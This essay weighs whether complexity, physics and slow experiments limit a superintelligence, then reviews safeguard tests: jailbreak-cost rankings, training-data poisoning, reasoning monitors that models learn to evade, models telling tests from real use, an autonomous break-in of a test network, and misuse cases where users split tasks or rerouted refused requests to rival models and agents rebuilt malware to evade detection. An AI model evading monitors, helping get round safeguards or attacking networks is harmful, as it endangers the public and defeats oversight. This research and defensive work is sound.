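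NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can quickly solve. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. The friends problem is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a quick method.

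Some critics of AI risk argue that a superintelligence could not do much better than people because most important tasks are NP-hard or worse. On this view, a far more powerful agent could handle only slightly larger cases and would gain only slightly more from them. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs this argument from writers such as Ramez Naam and rejects it. The argument is partly right. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a million times faster can add only about 20 to *n* in the same time.

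Naam applied a milder version to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the makers, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Intelligence would therefore not undergo runaway growth, at least with a fixed amount of computing.

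The weak step is the claim that important tasks are hard in the required sense. NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some inputs, but those may be inputs that nobody needs to solve. According to the essay, programs have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, a difference too small to matter to a haulage company or a smuggler.

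An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse robots can't see as well as people, so they follow lines and barcodes on the floor. Chess and Go are formally very hard on boards of unlimited size, yet programs beat the best human players at both. The essay quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. This seems decisive against a general limit on agents, since people don't solve the worst cases either.

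Computational hardness is a more serious obstacle when a defender creates it on purpose. Cryptographers choose a kind of problem for which nobody knows a shortcut, then generate a random example that an attacker has to solve. Encryption needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst case, because a cipher that is unbreakable for one key in a million and easy to break for the rest is useless. The assumption that such problems exist is stronger than P ≠ NP, and neither has been proved.

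### Conjectured limits that moved in 2026

People believe such assumptions partly because attempts to disprove them have failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from about two years earlier on why people believe that P ≠ NP. One reason is that many researchers had looked for quick methods and found none, though according to the note this is not mathematical evidence. A better reason is that a single quick method would solve everything in NP at once, which seems too good to be true. For some narrower conjectures, the only support in the note is the failed attempts and its author's opinion.

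One widely used conjecture fell in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether *n* on-off switches have a setting that meets a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from some smaller factors, the company's algorithm takes

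2^(constant × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

steps. The fraction log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* the algorithm eventually beats 2^(*cn*). OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

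"Eventually" here means at enormous problem sizes. Ignoring the constant, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million switches. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every setting. Even the best version needs at least 2^131071 switches and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

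For the same reason, the refutation does not by itself break encryption. The algorithm is also limited to 3-SAT and its close relatives, and does not cover NP problems in general. A programmer can rewrite a travelling salesman problem as a 3-SAT problem, but the rewriting adds so many switches that the saving disappears. The encryption in common use did not depend on the hypothesis either. Mathematicians have known for decades how to attack RSA, a widely used system, in less than exponential time, and its users choose keys long enough to allow for that.

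The attack on HAWK mattered more in practice, although it was a much smaller theoretical result. HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked with one researcher to find a better attack. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security. For example, an attack that once took 2^128 steps would take about 2^64, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

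HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, and the attack doesn't transfer to Falcon, a related scheme that is being standardized and rests on a different hard problem. The review process is meant to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and it did so here. But the experts' list of known attacks had for two years omitted one that a machine could find in 60 hours.

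On 30 November 2026, Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) described a forthcoming result whose apparent title concerns quantum algorithms and lattices, which underlie the newest encryption standards. Aaronson expected the result to be a major theoretical advance but not an imminent danger to any system in use.

AI has also made one limit more certain. In November 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Any method that calculates it using only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. No future system can avoid that limit if it uses only those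 operations. However, the theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, and it is hard to think of an attack that depends on calculating permanents this way.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. A proof either way might change little for defenders. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true while ordinary software solves every case anybody cares about.

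### Secrecy without a hardness assumption

The one-time pad is a cipher that keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter of the message forward in the alphabet by the number that the matching key letter stands for (A is 0, B is 1 and so on). The receiver shifts each letter back by the same number.

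Suppose a spy intercepts the encrypted message QXZKJV. The key QEGKHL decodes it to ATTACK, and the key NTUGWS decodes it to DEFEND. There are 308,915,776 possible six-letter messages, including nonsense, and each has exactly one key that turns it into QXZKJV. Since every key was equally likely, the intercepted letters give the spy no evidence about which six-letter message was sent. A spy who thought ATTACK twice as likely as DEFEND beforehand should still think so. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. A superintelligence that tried every key would only get a list of every possible six-letter message.

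The same arithmetic defeats a filter that has to judge identical requests from a criminal and an engineer.

The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A spy can also photograph the key, or read the message over the sender's shoulder. So the one-time pad completely prevents an eavesdropper from working out the message from the intercepted text, but it doesn't protect against other ways of getting the message. Attackers can also use it to hide their plans from the people trying to stop them.

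### Light, energy and slow experiments

No signal travels faster than light, and no experiment has found an exception. This hardly restricts an agent on Earth, because light would take less than a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the planet. The agent could coordinate its copies everywhere faster than a guard could react. The limit matters more inside a computer. Light travels only about 10 cm during one tick of a three-gigahertz chip, which makes it hard for a very large machine to work as a single fast unit. Thousands of machines can still work separately and exchange messages.

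Energy sets a stricter bound on some attacks. Thermodynamics implies that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as Landauer's limit. An attacker who tried every possible 256-bit key on an ordinary computer, erasing only one bit per key, would need at least as much energy as nearly three trillion stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes. For a 128-bit key, the minimum is only about as much electricity as the world generates in three days, although real chips use far more.

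No attacker could find the energy to try every 256-bit key this way. However, a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than the bound, and a large quantum computer could search the same keys in roughly 2^128 steps. The bound also applies only to trying keys one after another, and the attack on HAWK worked because it used a better method.

Experiments can be slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses these delays and treats intelligence as one of several ingredients of progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and people and laws cause delays. Suppose a project takes nine months of thought and three months of waiting for cultures to grow. An agent that thinks instantly still needs the three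 months, so it finishes the project only four times as fast.

Running experiments in parallel helps less when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last. If an agent has to do three experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that each call for a different next experiment, then doing all three stages at once means running every experiment it might need. That is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three. With ten stages, it would need more than a billion.

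Amodei doesn't think these delays set a fixed limit on progress. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He also expects an intelligent agent to find ways around bottlenecks over time, for instance by using cell cultures to learn what once required live animals.

The delays may be even shorter for an attacker. Much of the time it takes to develop a medical treatment is spent proving that it is safe, and a poisoner can skip that step. An attacker can also start from published experiments. But someone building an unfamiliar weapon has to test whether it works, which takes time, materials and space that defenders may notice.

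### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Similarly, a brilliant AI with no money, machines or permissions has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor want safety efforts to focus on stopping capability from turning into power.

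This describes well where defenders can act, but it is not a physical limit, because no law of nature prevents an AI from holding a bank account or running a factory. People decide how much access to give it, and they have strong commercial reasons to give it more. A capable system may also gain power that nobody meant to grant by stealing passwords or persuading an employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is plausible for the same reasons that a pinball's path is hard to predict. Their prediction about persuasion is less reassuring, because an agent no more persuasive than a good human swindler could still approach a million people at once.

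### Safeguards that rest on limits

In 2025 RAND proposed basing safeguards against a superintelligence on limits of this general kind. The attraction is that the defender wouldn't have to outthink the attacker. The main objection is that such safeguards already fail against human attackers, who are subject to the same limits.

Attackers can get around encryption without solving the hard mathematical problems it relies on. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods of the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency intercepted computers in the post and bugged them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins. A superintelligence could try the same methods, and presumably others.

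The objection is right that a limit can't protect a whole system by itself, but a limit that closes the easiest route can push attackers onto routes that defenders have a better chance of watching. The NSA intercepted computers in the post largely because good encryption is so hard to break directly, and interception takes staff, money and physical access. How much such a limit helps against a superintelligence depends on whether the remaining routes are harder for it, which we can't infer from the limit itself.

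The table ranks the limits from the most to the least firmly established.

| Limit | How firmly established | Effect on routes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the one-time pad | Proved, if the key is random, secret and used once | Closes one route, reading the message from the intercepted text |
| Speed of light | Physical law with no known exception | Closes almost nothing on Earth |
| Energy needed to erase a bit | Follows from thermodynamics, but some designs could avoid it | Closes the search for a 256-bit key on ordinary computers |
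| Chaos | Proved for simple models, uncertain for brains and societies | Closes plans that need one exact distant outcome and allow no correction |
| Slow experiments | Well documented for present methods, which may improve | Slows routes that need new physical knowledge |
| Hardness of breaking a cipher | Unproved, and sometimes wrong, as with HAWK | Closes direct codebreaking for as long as nobody finds a shortcut |
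| Lack of money, machines and access | Depends on what people allow | Closes or slows many routes while people maintain it |

The limits most certain to hold protect against very little. Lack of access protects against the most kinds of misuse, but it is also the easiest limit to lose. None of these limits covers every route to mass harm, and nobody can define those routes precisely enough to prove that all of them are blocked.

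Limits that only slow an attacker can still be useful because they give defenders time to act. If a weapon needs three months of laboratory work that no amount of intelligence can shorten, inspectors have three months to find the laboratory. The delay doesn't help if they aren't looking, or if the attacker finished the work before inspections began.

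## Experiments that test safeguards against deliberate attack

Lack of access to a dangerous capability protects well against misuse for as long as people can keep others from gaining access, and most safeguards on AI models are attempts to do that. Researchers test how well these safeguards work by attacking them, because no theorem or physical law determines the answer. Such an experiment can reveal weaknesses and estimate how much effort it takes to exploit them, but it can't show that nobody will find an easier way in.

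### How a safeguard test works

A test needs attackers, a fixed set of harmful requests, a grader, and a limit on the attackers' time and resources. The attackers, who may be hired experts, a program, or both, try to make the model answer requests it should refuse. The grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer would help someone do harm, since a model may agree to help and then write nonsense. Using the same requests for every model makes the results comparable. The limit must be reported with the result, because a safeguard that withstands an afternoon of attacks may fail within a month.

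A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Testers usually look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in some area of risk, because a single answer is of little use to an attacker who needs help with dozens of steps.

Testers can use failed attacks to estimate an upper limit on how often a safeguard fails, but not to prove that it always holds. If they draw *n* attacks at random from a collection and none works, they can be 95 per cent confident that the proportion of attacks in that collection that would work is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

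### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They then tested the main models of four companies with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. The test requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area. The price of a universal jailbreak is what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend, on average, to find one by random search.

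| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The prices for Grok and Gemini are based on an attacker with no skill. Random combinations beat Grok about 6 per cent of the time, while expert combinations beat it 77 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the rates were about 2 per cent and 46 per cent. A skilled attacker would therefore need only one or two tries, even though the experts had not tailored their combinations to a particular model.

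The prices also vary by area. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, a universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks cost only $24. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every area, but the technical report requires success in only one. The report's expert combinations included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 or did worse. SpaceXAI seems to have improved its defences only against biological misuse, which a single price for the whole model does not show.

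The zeros for Claude and GPT are good evidence against the view that every filter is easy to beat. Timm and colleagues got the same result for the previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI attributes the zeros to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and says that a known defence exists for every weakness it found in the other two models.

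But zero successes in 1,000 random tries is still consistent with a success rate as high as 0.3 per cent. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of the 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 combinations could work. The expert combinations also failed, which makes a number that high less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

A bigger gap is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these are more complex and expensive to run. A determined attacker would have good reason to try them. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound on the cost of one way of searching, and someone with a better method might pay less.

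Some attacks begin during training. The *International AI Safety Report* describes research in which planting as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it misbehave when it later received particular prompts. Testers who only send requests to the finished model would probably never come across those prompts.

### The cheapest model sets the price

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. If several models are capable enough to help with a harmful task, the attacker pays the price of the easiest one to break:

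price of attack = the lowest price among the models that are capable enough

Among the four models FAR.AI tested, that price is $58. It would stay the same even if Anthropic made Claude a thousand times harder to break, but it would rise to more than $14,000 if SpaceXAI and Google matched the other two companies' safeguards. Once a company's safeguards are stronger than its rivals', improving them further keeps its own model from being used in a crime but does little to prevent the crime, because an attacker can use a rival's model.

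This holds only if the weaker models can carry out the attack. If only one company's model can, the attacker has no alternative, so that company's safeguards matter a great deal until another company catches up. Switching models also takes time and leaves traces. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker settles for something less severe, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds a model whose safeguards fail. Companies could improve their odds by telling each other whom they have banned.

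FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it in the AI systems they buy. This would make the least protected commercial models harder to attack, but it would not affect attackers who download a model and run it themselves.

### Safeguards after the weights are public

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. Filtering and refusal training change the model itself, so unlike monitoring and access control, they are still part of it when someone downloads the weights.

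The *International AI Safety Report* assesses most of these practices. The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds a warning about evaluations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models for dangerous abilities, covers what developers lose when they release a model. The table combines their findings.

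| Practice | While the developer runs the model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Promising against complex abilities such as weapons development, less so against simple ones such as writing abuse | Seems to last better than the alternatives |
| Refusal training | Helps, but attackers keep finding ways round it | Users can often remove it easily |
| Monitoring | Catches many harmful requests and answers, but a skilled attacker can target each layer | The developer can't enforce it |
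| Access control | The developer can ban users or withdraw the model | Lost for good |
| Evaluation before release | Guides the choice of safeguards, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use | Can inform the decision to release, which nobody can reverse |

Filtering probably lasts because the model never learned the dangerous knowledge, so a user would have to find the material and train the model on it. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" such knowledge after training, but others have reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Filtering still has limits. Training sets are so large that developers struggle to be sure they have removed everything, and some dangerous abilities are inseparable from useful ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes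 as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer could hardly filter out that skill without also weakening the model's ability to write software.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for suspicious steps. But training the model on what the monitor finds can undermine the monitoring, because the model may learn to leave those steps out and still give the same harmful answer. Refusal training has the more familiar problem that there are always new attacks to train against. One public contest cited in the *International AI Safety Report* collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

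If the service-level safeguards disappear on release, the key question is how soon an open-weight model can match the guarded one. The institute tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model just under seven months older, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

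Safeguards barely slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past its refusals. It would also save attackers money. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost an average of $0.28 at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5.

A good safeguard on a closed model gives defenders four to seven months to prepare for hacking. That is long enough to repair a lot of software if the people responsible for it use the closed model to look for flaws. It is less likely to be long enough for other kinds of defence, such as developing a vaccine, and the institute's tests cover only cyberattacks.

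### Novices at the laboratory bench

Breaking a safeguard leads to harm only if the attacker then gets help they couldn't have found elsewhere and can use it. Researchers measure this extra help, called uplift, by giving the AI to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with participants who go without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what an attacker would gain after getting past the filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over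 eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but not in laboratory technique.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also reached this goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had more successes on all but one.

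The exception was the end of a task that involved assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the AI models, perhaps because it is easier to copy a demonstration than to follow written instructions.

Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the data from all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI slightly hindering participants or more than doubling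 their success rate. It does make it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave beginners the skills of a virologist.

Hong and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Gains of 1.42 times at each of three independent tasks would multiply to 2.9 times for all three. The estimate is probably lower because the same people tend to do well at several tasks, and because AI did not help equally with each.

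Computer-based tests have produced very different results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Both kinds of result are believable, because a model can supply the knowledge needed to answer a question about a failed experiment but can't use a chat window to pass on the practice needed to grow cells without contaminating them.

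The laboratory trial may still understate the danger because its models are well over a year old and its participants were novices. A trained biologist would recognize bad advice and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

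The trial also made the task easier by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies they needed to order, yet about 94 per cent still failed. A real attacker would have to obtain all this without arousing suspicion, and would probably have to buy DNA.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse or investigate a match. This screening can stop people who can't make the DNA themselves, and researchers can test it by attacking it, as they do with filters on AI models.

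In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, tested the screening software that DNA companies use. They used freely available AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins and ran the corresponding sequences through the software, which missed many of them. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated software caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work like the originals. They did all this on computers and made none of the dangerous proteins, so they measured how well the software recognized a design but didn't test whether a missed design would work.

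If each order had an independent 3 per cent chance of slipping through, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 23 orders. But unlike a chatbot user, this attacker has to pay and give a delivery address every time, and the earlier orders would have been flagged. A company that investigates the first flagged order may stop the attacker well before the 23rd. Protection therefore depends as much on what companies do after an order is flagged as on the software.

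How well DNA screening works also depends on the companies that don't screen, because an attacker can go to the least careful supplier, as with AI models. But making DNA takes physical equipment, whereas some AI models can be downloaded, so regulators can at least hope to find every DNA supplier. That will become harder as machines for making DNA become smaller and cheaper.

### A network with no planted way in

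A cyberattack needs no laboratory or deliveries, so an AI agent can carry out every step itself. This makes uplift easier to measure, because the tester can let the agent attempt the attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network whose builders had put in a path for the attacker to find. According to the AI Security Institute, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, describes it as having stronger security controls and no planted way in.

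Building and securing Zero Energy took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive wrote that he had expected the network to hold for much longer.

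This is close to a direct test of whether closing the known routes closes all of them. Competent people built a network, followed many of the recommended practices and did not deliberately leave an opening, and the models still found a way in. They did it partly by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its networks before. This suggests that a defender's failure to think of a route is weak evidence that a system like this won't find one.

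Several conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The mistake weakens the result, but real companies also make mistakes when setting up their networks. The missing security team matters more, because fifteen hours would give an alert defender a good chance to notice the intruder and shut it out. Nobody knows yet how often the model would succeed against such a defender, or how much quieter it could be if it had to hide.

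Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model's success rate against Zero Energy is high. A model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. But all the attempts were on one network, so they don't give a success rate for companies in general.

The result shows that without the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, $168 would buy an attempt that used to need a team of skilled people. As a hypothetical example, if a universal jailbreak for the model cost $14,000 to find, it would account for nearly the whole price of attacking one target. But an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak. Spread over 100 targets, it would add only $140 to each, for a total of $308 per target. The safeguard keeps attacks expensive only if the developer notices the jailbreak early and blocks it, so that the attacker has to keep paying for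 new ones.

That calculation will stop mattering once an open-weight model can do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, a comparable one will arrive between March and June 2027, and attackers will then pay only for the computing. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the large jumps in ability that began in April. The wait may therefore be longer, but companies with weaker networks than Zero Energy would be unwise to count on that.

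## Records of real misuse and failed isolation

A test such as Zero Energy ends when the attacker wins or runs out of time. Real attackers can go elsewhere after a refusal, come back under another name, or fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Many records of their activity come from AI companies that investigate their own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they show what some users managed to do but not how often such misuse happens.

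### A rocket test in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km and on a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

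A group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group during an internal investigation into weapons work, banned its accounts and shared information with outside partners. By then the group had a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. The ban deprived the group of what amounted to a team of software engineers, but it kept the toolkit and any code it had saved.

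Anthropic describes five more weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia. A small team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work. A Chinese researcher developed 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. In Moscow, a procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite trade controls. Each of the manager's requests, for a price quote or a list of suppliers, looked routine. Glukhov and colleagues described the same difficulty, that a harmful task can be made up of harmless parts.

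Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon. Most of the other development projects had reached only specifications, simulations or test hardware. The developers already had relevant expertise and equipment, so Claude mainly saved them labour. The laboratory trial with novices could not have measured this kind of uplift, which matters most when a project is short of skilled workers rather than ideas.

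### Biologists with a second model

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help in designing vaccines, but this project was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent the request to a competitor's model.

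Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models without trying Claude first. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

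The filters did more to hinder a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. This person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, so the filters reduced how much Claude helped but didn't stop the research.

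In another case, a user drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses with the much stronger Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the plan was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Knowing what that gene does would be just as useful to someone who wanted to strengthen a virus. Two other researchers redesigned toxins largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these were new compounds that might become medicines.

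Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are stronger evidence that researchers can evade access controls than evidence that anyone is building a biological weapon. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones here, and that companies will also have to check users and their institutions.

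### Hackers on stolen accounts

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then published a searchable database of people affiliated with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. Banning the account used in such an attack achieves little, because it belongs to the customer whose key was stolen. The AI company has to cancel the key, and the attacker can look for another.

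A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. When defenders blocked one version, the agents made another, much as Arbital's imaginary AI switched to a similar plan whenever its programmers forbade one. Another group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, used agents to look for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

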